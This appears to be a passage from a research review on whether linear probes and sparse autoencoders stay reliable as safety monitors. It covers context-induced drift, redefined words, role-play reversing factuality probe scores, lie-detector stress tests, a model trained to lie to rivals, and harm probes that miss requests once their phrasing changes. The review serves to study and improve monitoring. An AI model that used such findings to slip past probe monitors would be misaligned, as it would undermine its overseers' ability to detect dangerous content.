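Reading bindings this way requires choosing the relations and properties in advance. A monitor for redefined words would need a relation like StandsFor(parcel, bomb) and a list of every dangerous thing it should detect. It would also have to read the right tokens. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained 100 yes-or-no probes, one per object, on texts about the changing contents of several boxes. The probes did not recover the full contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the final token. The model apparently stores no complete summary there, so a probe that reads only the end of a text can miss a binding that the model could still look up.

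### Familiar words with new neighbours

Context can also change how a whole group of words relate to each other, which is closer to giving them new meanings than binding one item to another is. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk over the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list. The prompt never mentioned a grid, so the model had to predict a valid next word from the examples alone.

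The team averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens. To see how the averages were arranged, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. After enough of the walk, a plot of the first two components looked like the grid, with neighbouring words close together. They also measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

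E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the average activation of word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. (It would also be zero if all 16 words had the same activation, but the plots show that they stayed distinct.) The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. With larger grids, the steep climb started later.

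The new arrangement was strongest in the deeper layers. In another test, the words were arranged in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. Their activations were still close together at layer 6, as expected for two fruits, but were on opposite sides by layer 26.

Representations of weekdays were more resistant to change. Models already represent the days in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a scrambled ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. The first two principal components, which account for the most variation in the activations, still showed the calendar order, and the scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth. The model nevertheless learned to predict valid neighbours in the scrambled ring. A probe fitted to ordinary text could therefore easily keep reading the old order even when the model's behaviour follows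 the new one.

#### Learning a structure or copying neighbours?

The grid can be explained without supposing that the words took on new meanings. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), Arditi argues that the model solves the task by copying, using induction circuits. An induction circuit is a pair of attention mechanisms that predicts "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so these predictions are always valid.

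To test this, Arditi switched off attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. The model's accuracy, normally about 0.90, fell to about 0.40 without the 32 heads most typical of the copying step and to about 0.30 without the 32 heads that most consistently attend to the previous word. Switching off 32 other heads at random lowered it only to about 0.85. The grid pattern remained without the copying heads but disappeared without the previous-word heads.

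Arditi explains the grid pattern as a by-product of those previous-word heads. They mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, which in this task is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, "apple" becomes "apple" plus a blend of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this with 16 random vectors, adding to each one the average of its neighbours:

ẽ_i = e_i + (average of e_j over the neighbours j of i)

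One such step was enough to produce a clear grid. The imitation leaves out most of what a real model does, and Arditi acknowledges that it doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the text even though the previous-word heads are active from the start.

If this account is right, drift is weaker evidence of a new meaning than it seems. A word's activation can move simply because the surrounding words are different. That movement could also change the score of a probe for a dangerous concept, even if the model does not represent the word's new meaning.

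Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) report evidence against one version of the copying account in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. When they tested Gemma-2-27B on five-word walks, showing it the same walk earlier in the text made almost no difference to its predictions, so the model was not depending on copies of whole sequences. But the test did not exclude pairs of adjacent words, which are all that Arditi's rule needs.

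In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) intervened on activations using pairs of prompts that ended on the same word, one a walk on a grid and the other a walk on a ring. When they copied the last activation of the grid prompt into the ring prompt at a late layer, the model's preference switched almost completely to grid neighbours. The copying also made the model favour neighbours that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to the activations of new ring prompts moved the model's preference about 45% of the way to the grid, while random vectors and vectors made with shuffled labels had almost no effect. When one prompt mixed walks from both structures, the activations showed both layouts, in directions at right angles to each other.

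They conclude that copying and learning of the overall structure operate side by side. The evidence for copying is stronger. The neighbours missing from the ring prompt had almost certainly occurred in the 1,400-token grid prompt, so the model could have copied them there and the transplanted activation could have carried them over. Learning the structure should also improve the fit over a ring walk, but by one measure it got slightly worse. Their version of the Dirichlet energy, where lower means a better fit, was 0.785 early in the walk and 0.828 at the end. The steering result is harder to explain by copying, since one fixed vector worked across many prompts, but the effect was much weaker for pairs of neighbours that the prompt had not shown.

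Even where the new layout forms, the model may not be able to use it in another task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave four open models a random walk followed by a puzzle about the same words. The models had to work out a rule, such as "go two steps down the grid", from examples. On the four-by-four grid, they got about 40% of these puzzles right. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so a large part of the difficulty was in using what they had learned from the walk. The words' activations also matched the grid less well in the puzzle than in the walk, so a redefinition learned from usage can weaken when the word reappears in a different kind of text.

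### A stated new order for the weekdays

Showing the model a new order through examples left the usual calendar in place. *Context is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested stating the new order without examples. The prompt announced a redefined calendar, listed the seven days in a scrambled order and added that "the normal order does NOT apply". A question or a neutral remark about one of the days followed.

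They read the activation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers, just before the model began its answer. For each day they averaged this activation over many differently worded prompts, which gave seven average activations, c_1 to c_7. They subtracted the mean of all seven, because activations in a language model share a large common component that hides the differences between them. They then computed the distance between every pair of days,

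D_ij = 1 − cos(c_i − c̄, c_j − c̄)

and compared these distances with the distances around an ideal ring:

T_ij = min(|i − j|, 7 − |i − j|)

If the new order begins with Wednesday and Monday, those two are one step apart on the imposed ring and two steps apart on the calendar. The similarity score is the Spearman correlation between D and T over all 21 pairs, which compares how the two sets of distances rank the pairs. It is +1 if the rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. Each model gets one score for the imposed order and one for the natural order, both computed from the same activations.

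At that point in the text, the score in Gemma-31B, averaged over ten scrambled orders, was +0.87 for the imposed order and −0.03 for the natural calendar order, which had almost disappeared.

| Model | Imposed order: days | Imposed order: months | Natural order: days | Natural order: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | +0.81 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | +0.54 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
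| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | +0.59 | −0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | +0.71 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.44 | +0.19 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.38 |

Some smaller models failed to reorganise the days. Qwen-9B kept them in their natural order, and Llama-8B scored only 0.08 for the imposed order. Size doesn't fully explain these failures, because the small Gemma-E2B reorganised the days quite well and Qwen-9B did reorganise the months.

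Several controls support the main result. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven days, the imposed order tied with 14 others for the best fit, and most of those were the same ring started at a different day or read backwards. The imposed order also still scored higher when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a short story, although the gap between the two scores shrank to about 0.5 in Gemma-31B and 0.4 in Qwen-27B. When a prompt arranged the weekdays as a family tree, the ring disappeared and the activations grouped the days by generation. The method also worked on unrelated nouns, for which the model had no earlier order.

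#### Swapping one day for another

David and Fomin tested whether the model uses the new order by replacing the activation of the day in the question with that of another day from the same prompt. Suppose the question is which day follows Wednesday, and they insert the activation of Monday. If the new calendar puts Friday after Monday, the model should answer "Friday" if it uses the new order and "Tuesday" if it uses the ordinary one.

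With swaps in the middle layers of Gemma-31B, the answers matched this prediction every time, for both calendars, across 42 pairs of days and two scrambled orders. Qwen-27B and Gemma-12B did equally well. A random vector of the same size changed the answer only at the chance rate, so the disturbance alone didn't cause the effect. In smaller models, the swaps worked only in early layers or for only one of the two calendars.

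The swap shows that the model gets the day in question from that activation and then applies whichever order the prompt has set. It doesn't show that the ring of activations produces the answer, because the researchers measured the ring at the last token but made the swap at the day's own token. They also acknowledge that they have not identified the direction that carries the order. The inserted activation gave the right answer under either calendar, as one would expect if it mainly carried the day's identity.

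#### Why the two weekday experiments disagree

Park and colleagues found that the calendar order dominated, while David and Fomin found that it nearly vanished. The experiments differ in at least three ways, including that one taught the new order through examples and the other stated it as a rule. This difference probably matters, because Lepori and colleagues found that models used an explicit description much better than a pattern they had to work out.

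The result also depends on which token's activations are read. Park and colleagues averaged activations at the weekday tokens, while David and Fomin read them at the end of the prompt. When David and Fomin looked at the day's own token in Gemma-31B, its activations still followed the calendar order. The two results are therefore compatible, because the old order can persist at the word while the activations just before the model answers follow the new one.

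The two studies also used different models. Park and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, and an instruction-tuned version of that model failed to build the imposed order in David and Fomin's tests. A larger model might have overridden the calendar in Park's experiment as well. Neither study varied the three factors separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### When drift changes a probe's score

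Large drift doesn't necessarily change what a probe reports. If a new context moves the activation from h to h + Δh, the score goes from w·h + b to w·(h + Δh) + b, and the change is

Δs = w·Δh = ‖w‖ ‖Δh‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the probe's direction. At right angles cos θ is zero, which is why such movement leaves the score unchanged.

For example, a three-dimensional probe might have w = (1, 2, 0) and b = −4 and raise a flag when its score is above zero.

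| | Activation | Length of movement | Cosine distance from the start | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | (4, 2, 1) | | | 4 |
| Context A | (2, 3, 7) | 6.4 | 0.42 | 4 |
| Context B | (3, 0, 1) | 2.2 | 0.10 | −1 |

Context A moves the activation by (−2, 1, 6), but the probe's score stays the same because w·Δh = −2 + 2 + 0 = 0. Context B moves the activation only about a third as far, by (−1, −2, 0), but it lowers the score by 5 (w·Δh = −1 − 4 = −5), and the probe no longer flags it. The distance an activation moves therefore doesn't, by itself, determine whether the flag disappears.

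Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so most directions are nearly at right angles to any given w. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A random movement would therefore change the score by about 1/64 as much as a movement of the same length along w. But drift caused by context is not random, and some of it is along w. For example, probes for whether a statement is true can give opposite results for the same statement at different points in a conversation.

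When context changes the right answer, a probe's score should change too. In the simplified picture, an activation is the sum of a part u for the dangerous word and a part m for the dangerous meaning, at right angles to each other. If context gives the word a harmless meaning, m becomes −m, so Δh = −2m and the score changes by −2(w·m). If the probe has no weight along m, its score stays the same. For a difference-of-means probe, w points along u + m. If we ignore the constant and the scaling, the score goes from ‖u‖² + ‖m‖² to ‖u‖² − ‖m‖². If ‖u‖² is 3 and ‖m‖² is 1, the score falls from 4 to 2. The score reflects the new meaning, but it is still above a threshold of zero, so the probe still flags the word as dangerous. The scrambled weekdays in Park's experiment may be a similar case, since the new order was present but the old one was larger.

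The experiments on changed contexts used ambiguous nouns, names and countries, boxes, fruit and weekdays. They show that context can move activations a long way and that the movement can reflect a new meaning. But a danger probe's score changes with w·Δh, the movement along the probe's direction, and none of the experiments measured this for a weapon, a cyberattack or any other dangerous concept.

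#### A harm probe whose model changed

The closest measurement for a harm probe comes from Tsatsos, who changed the model and kept the prompts the same. He trained harm probes on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two descendants of each: a chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation, here meaning further training on text written by a stronger model. He measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated in each descendant.

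The directions rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes ranked prompts almost as well as before or slightly better. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts. Under distillation, directions unrelated to safety rotated about as much as the harm direction.

The probes also did better than the angles alone would predict. If safe and unsafe prompts formed two equally round clouds and rotation were the only source of loss, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between the clouds. Tsatsos calculated the separation from the AUROC:

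d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For the distilled models, the angles predict that the probes keep 82 to 86% of the separation that a newly trained probe would find. They actually kept 88 to 98%. This is what one would expect if part of the rotation was at right angles to w, though Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four model families.

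The thresholds held up less well than the rankings. On the base models, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at the same threshold they flagged 38 to 68% on the distilled models. AUROC can't detect this kind of shift because it depends only on the ranking. If every activation moves by the same Δh, every score changes by w·Δh and the ranking stays the same, but more harmless prompts can end up above a fixed threshold. A long shared context could have the same effect on a monitor.

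The prompts in this study kept their meaning, so a good probe's scores should have stayed the same, but they must change when context redefines a word. A probe that is unaffected by irrelevant changes in the activations might also miss the changes that encode a new meaning, and only a test that changes the meaning can show whether it does.

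## Fixed probes followed through a conversation

The closest published experiment to a redefinition test is in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), by Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They kept the model, the probe and the scored sentences the same and changed only the conversation before them. They followed factuality probes through several conversations and found that the same answer to the same question could move from one side of the probe to the other.

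### Scoring both answers to a question

To get yes/no questions with clear answers, the team had a language model write questions on a topic and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" is correct for half of the questions, so a probe can't do well just by preferring one answer. General questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer whatever came before. Other questions matched a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) for a conversation about machine consciousness.

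They gave each question to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. Because the answer is part of the input, the probe can also score answers that the model would not have chosen. They trained the probe, a logistic regression, to separate factual from non-factual answers on 90% of the general questions. They used the other 10% to choose a layer where the probe worked well, both with no context and within the conversations they planned to test. They then kept the probe fixed while they replayed a conversation and asked the questions after each turn.

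A margin score summarises the results for a set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, a_i⁺ is the factual answer to question q_i, and a_i⁻ is the non-factual one. Suppose that a set has two questions (the numbers are invented). With no context, the factual answers score 2.0 and 1.5, and the non-factual ones −1.0 and −0.5. The margin is 3.0 + 2.0 = 5.0. After a conversation, the factual answers score −1.5 and 0.5, and the non-factual ones 1.0 and 0.0. The margin is now −2.5 + 0.5 = −2.0. It is negative because the probe strongly prefers the wrong answer to one question, although it still ranks the answers to the other correctly.

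Both answers follow the same context, so anything the context adds equally to both scores cancels out. A general shift towards "Yes" also cancels, because it raises the margin for half of the questions and lowers it for the other half. A negative margin therefore means the context has affected factual and non-factual answers differently. But the margin, like AUROC, doesn't show uniform shifts. Lampinen and colleagues saw such a shift in the conversation about consciousness, where all answers moved somewhat towards the non-factual side.

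### Opposite day

The simplest context was a game in which the user says it is opposite day and asks the model to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples follow, in which the model's scripted answers are that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is bigger than the sun.

With no context, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to science questions that were not in its training data. The separation shrank after the instruction and reversed after the examples. An ethics probe, trained the same way on questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Gemma itself gave the factual answer to 99.0% of the general questions with no context, but to only 11.8% on opposite day.

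Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give. In ordinary prompts the expected answer is also the factual one, so the training data couldn't distinguish them. They retrained the factuality probe with opposite-day versions of the general questions added, still labelled by the facts. On opposite day the expected answer is false, so a probe that detects only the expected answer can't fit both the ordinary and the opposite-day examples. They used this retrained probe for the main results that follow.

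### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The retrained probe still reversed in two longer conversations. One was a published exchange between a person and a model other than Gemma about whether that model was conscious. In the other, the model begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The team replayed both to Gemma as if Gemma had written the model's side.

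| Context | Questions | Factual answers with no context | Factual answers in context | Probe margin in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite day | General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | Negative (original probe) |
| Consciousness | General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | Positive, roughly preserved |
| Consciousness | Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras | General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | Positive, roughly preserved |
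| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Negative |

The probe mostly classified general facts as it had before, so the conversations didn't simply break it. The reversal was limited to questions about the conversation's topic, and it appeared at nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality at all. The opposite-day training seems to have helped little, since probes without it gave similar results in both conversations.

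The source of the replies also made little difference. When the team repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing the replies, making only small changes to the user's messages to fit them, the margin for the consciousness questions again became negative.

### Arguments, stories and a self-critique

In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the probe's scores swung depending on which side the model was playing. A lasting change in what the model had learned about itself would not reverse with every change of speaker.

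Stories had much less effect. In these prompts, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores for related questions hardly changed. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma, but still far less than after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that playing a part matters more than reading about one. But there were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in content as well as framing.

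Finally, the team added one more exchange to the chakras conversation. The user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. This moved the margin for the chakra questions much of the way back, but not above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts fell, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. A probe score can therefore get worse without a matching change in behaviour.

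### Other models, another method and steering

Among the Gemma 3 models, the 12-billion-parameter version showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version hardly changed. This trend may depend more on how well a model uses a long context than on its size. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result for both factuality and ethics. It was unsuitable for the longer conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no context, which is close to guessing.

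The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of the general questions correctly with no context. After the conversations, these probes often did worse than chance even on general facts, so avoiding labels made the problem worse.

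Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The team fitted a new direction that predicted, from activations at the token just before the answer, whether the model would say "Yes". With no context, adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes". After the chakras conversation, it pushed the model towards "No". After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed the model towards "Yes", so a direction that works after one long conversation may fail after another.

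A remapped label can cause the opposite problem. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept a task the same but changed which output label stood for which answer. The models followed the new mapping, but the steering effect did not reverse with it, and part of that effect stayed tied to the literal label. This remapping is close to a redefinition, and the result shows that a fixed direction can stay tied to a word after the model adopts the word's new use.

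### Truth, role or expected answer

The facts about chakras don't change during a conversation, so a probe that tracked truth would keep ranking the factual answers higher. This probe did not, and there are at least two possible explanations. It might track what is true according to the role the model is playing, or it might track the answer the model would give.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation, which fits the swings in the argument, the weak effect of stories and the partial recovery after the self-critique. It also fits the results of *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which measured how far Qwen 3 32B's activations moved from those of its usual assistant persona during simulated conversations. The activations moved only slightly when the conversation was about coding or writing, but a long way in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. However, that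 measurement tracks the persona, not how the model represents particular facts.

Role-play also changes what some of the questions mean. In "Do you experience qualia?", "you" could refer to Gemma or to the character it is playing. If the character is conscious, "Yes" is correct within the role. For such questions, the conversation may have changed what "you" refers to, a small rebinding, and the probe would then be following it correctly. General science questions contain no such word, which might partly explain why they stayed in place.

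The other explanation is that the probe follows the expected answer. Gemma's behaviour and the probe's scores mostly changed together, as the table shows. Opposite-day training rules out a probe that follows only the expected answer, but it covers only one kind of inversion. A direction could separate facts from the answers a game requires but not from the answers a character would give.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier truth and lie probes, one of them in two versions, on cases built to separate what a persona believes from the answer it is expected to give. In one test, the persona privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but is not told to say so. On Llama 3.3 70B, four of the probes still ranked the true answer higher almost every time, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. In another test, the prompt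 asks for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round ones. All but one of the probes generally ranked the wrong answer in the right format higher, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception was a probe built from a single question, which ranked true answers last in the test of private beliefs.

Many truth probes respond strongly to whether an answer follows instructions, and some of them are unaffected by what a persona believes. This makes the expected-answer explanation more plausible for Lampinen's result too, although von Klinski and colleagues did not test Lampinen's probe.

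#### Role-play that leaves truth scores in place

Role-play does not always change whether a truth probe classifies a statement as true or false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements the figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements the figure would have rejected on the same topics. A system prompt alone made the model identify as the character every time. The probe scored the statements the character would have believed slightly higher than the others, but still classified them as false.

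These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that truth scores follow the current role. Sturgeon and colleagues scored standalone statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers to questions. Position alone probably doesn't explain why the results differ, because Sturgeon and colleagues found much the same with an earlier method that puts the statements in the model's turn.

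The content of the context may matter more. One of Sturgeon's role-play methods gave the model a history of speaking in the role, using up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about a character's life. The chakras conversation, by contrast, contains claims about the subject of the later questions. Conversations that varied the role and the claims separately could test this.

Training changed the scores more than role-play did. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the scores of falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in the Llama version. Fine-tuning the same model to play historical figures raised the scores of falsehoods those figures believed by only 0.05.

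#### Updating on the context

A third account treats role-play as a kind of inference. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model holds probabilities over hidden concepts, such as which persona it should adopt, and the context updates them by Bayes' rule:

P(c | x) ∝ P(x | c) · P(c)

where c is a concept and x is the text so far. More examples of a persona change the first factor, and steering changes the second. The paper predicts that behaviour will switch suddenly once enough examples have accumulated, which resembles the quick reversals on opposite day. But in the simplest version of this account, steering towards a concept always makes it more probable, whatever the context. It therefore doesn't explain why the same steering direction pushed Gemma towards "Yes" before the chakras conversation and towards "No" after it.

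A probe's score sometimes changes for no good reason. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues put one sentence before another and measured how the first changed the truth score of the second. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" should raise the score of "The children are wet". The probes generally did respond to relevant sentences, but they also often responded to unrelated sentences and even to random characters.

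### Training on inverted contexts

The opposite-day retraining is an example of a more general repair: include contexts in the training data where the intended label and its rival disagree. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why this is necessary. In a simple game, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. When the model is talking to an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be reading either. With a rival, the two labels are opposites, so for any such probe

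AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu tested this on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, so it detected the prescribed answer almost perfectly (0.994). A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. The true bit was still readable, so a reversed score is not evidence that a model has lost or hidden the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also stated the bit outright, which made the test easier than detecting a lie about something the model has to work out.

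The same study supports Lampinen's choice to keep one probe fixed. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. When he trained a new probe for each wording, using only ally trials, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a separate reference wording and then kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Retraining a probe in each context can therefore make a model's representations seem to change more than they did. But fixed probes trained on prompts that stated the bit had AUROCs as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer it, while newly trained probes reached 1.000.

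Von Klinski and colleagues got the best results from this kind of repair with more natural text. They trained a probe on simple true and false statements and added questions where a system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. They then tested it on 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and an orthodox Party member from Orwell's *1984*. To stop the probe from relying on the system prompt, they placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

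| Probe | AUROC with each answer after its own prompt | AUROC with both answers after the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Same kinds of statement, no forced wrong answers | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest against dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |

The two probes at the bottom did well only when the prompt revealed the answer. The repaired probe stayed at 0.900 or above on all three models tested, including Gemma 3 27B, whose factuality scores reversed in the chakras conversation. The choice of model therefore can't explain why one repair worked and the other did not. The tests differed in other ways. Von Klinski and colleagues used a single question and answer each time, read a whole sentence at its end-of-turn token, and trained on several formats. They name long conversations as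 a next step, and their repair has not yet been tested under the conditions in which opposite-day training fell short.

Training probes on more varied data also helped in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues. Probes trained on one type of truth, such as logic or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on other types. But these probes did little better than guessing when a model changed its answer to please a user, or when the prompt told it to play a dishonest person and a true statement broke the instruction. A single probe trained on all these settings did well on all of them. This shows that a shared direction exists, but builders can only include the settings they know about.

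Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had two small Llama models answer questions as characters such as a whistleblower or a spin doctor, and found the main directions along which the models' activations differed between characters. Probes that used only those directions usually transferred better between datasets of deceptive or flattering answers than probes that used the full activations, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. If much of the change in a probe's score comes from the model's role, measuring the role separately could help a monitor correct for it, but this study did not track a role through a conversation.

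### From factuality to danger

Lampinen's experiment shows that a probe's score can depend on the earlier text as well as the words being scored. The probe ranked the two possible answers to "Do you experience qualia?" in opposite orders before and after the conversation, although the question and answers were the same tokens both times.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that danger probes fail. The long conversations tested only factuality. What counts as true can depend on the role being played, since a character can hold false beliefs about chemistry, but a working bomb recipe is dangerous whoever recites it. The ethics probe is closer to a danger probe, but the team reported its reversal only for opposite day, before they had repaired the training data. They also used only a few conversations, all of them extreme, and no word in them except "you" clearly changed meaning. Some evidence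 even points the other way: *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found that harmful and benign conversations became easier to separate as attacks went on.

The labelling problem does apply to danger probes. If a model would refuse every harmful prompt in a probe's training set and answer every harmless one, "harmful" and "the model would refuse" are the same label on that set. When a conversation persuades the model to comply with a harmful request, the two labels differ, and the probe might follow either. The equivalent of opposite-day training would be to add harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. For redefined words, the training set would need all four combinations of word and meaning.

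### Features with a single label

The same concern applies to tools that look for concepts without training a probe for each, such as the widely used sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts where it is most active. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this assumes a feature keeps one meaning throughout a text. A feature labelled "explosives" on ordinary documents might not mean the same thing late in a long conversation.

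Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace part of the problem to how sparse autoencoders learn. The training objective treats the features at each token as independent of those at every other token:

P(z_1, …, z_T) = P(z_1) · P(z_2) · … · P(z_T)

where z_t is the list of feature strengths at token t. Real activations are far from independent. Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in an activation, and that activations used more dimensions as a text went on. They propose splitting each activation into a part that the earlier text predicts and a part that is new at that token. A redefinition given earlier in the text might then show up mainly in the predictable part, though they did not test one.

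Other researchers have changed the autoencoder. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a penalty that encourages some features to stay active across neighbouring tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a learned rate of change for each feature, and finds that slow features are harder to explain from the surrounding text than fast ones. This is a problem for monitoring, because slow features are more likely to carry a meaning set many sentences earlier. A feature could also stay active through a whole conversation while what it represents changes.

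## Matched texts: same words with other meanings, same phrasing with other words

Lampinen and colleagues kept the scored sentences the same and changed the conversation before them. Other researchers instead change one property of the scored text itself, such as its content or phrasing, and measure how the probe's score changes. These experiments mostly use probes for harmful requests, so they are more directly relevant to dangerous concepts than the work on factuality. They also show that phrasing can affect a probe's score more than the words or their meanings do.

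### Harmful phrasing without harmful content

Wang and colleagues trained each probe to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless ones. On held-out texts from the same two collections, accuracy was above 98%. On new collections, it fell by up to 99 percentage points. One probe on Gemma-3-27B separated the harmful prompts in ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca's everyday instructions with 99.4% accuracy. The same probe flagged only 1.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and none of those in HarmBench.

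Most of the lost accuracy came from harmful prompts that the probes missed. Across seven models and two training sets, the probes flagged at most 43% of AdvBench and 31% of HarmBench, but they correctly passed 79 to 95% of the prompts in a new harmless collection. A probe that reacted mainly to dangerous words should have made the opposite error, since AdvBench is full of such words. Style is a better explanation, because ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe could do well in training by treating questions as harmful, and it would then miss AdvBench. The team did not isolate this cue. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so the probes may have ranked the new prompts better than these figures suggest.

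On the familiar data, a Naive Bayes classifier that only counts words or short word sequences did nearly as well as the probes. Its accuracy ranged from 84 to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to tell these collections apart, though this doesn't prove that the probes use it.

In the team's main experiment, the bomb-to-bread replacement mentioned earlier, GPT-4o replaced the harmful terms in each prompt while keeping the grammar and length, then rephrased the harmless result. The probes in the table below learned to separate AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts.

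| Share flagged as malicious | Original AdvBench requests | Harmless content, same phrasing | Harmless content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | about 99% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 99% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | about 99% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The probe on Gemma classified 24.4% of the cleaned texts and 82.7% of the rephrased ones correctly. Replacing the content lowered the share of flagged texts by about 23 percentage points, and changing the phrasing lowered it by another 58. The replacement changed both the words and their meaning, so in this test phrasing affected the verdicts more than words and meaning combined. A text's score can fall a long way and still be above the threshold, so counting verdicts may understate the effect of content on the scores. Logistic regression and a small neural network gave similar results on the cleaned texts.

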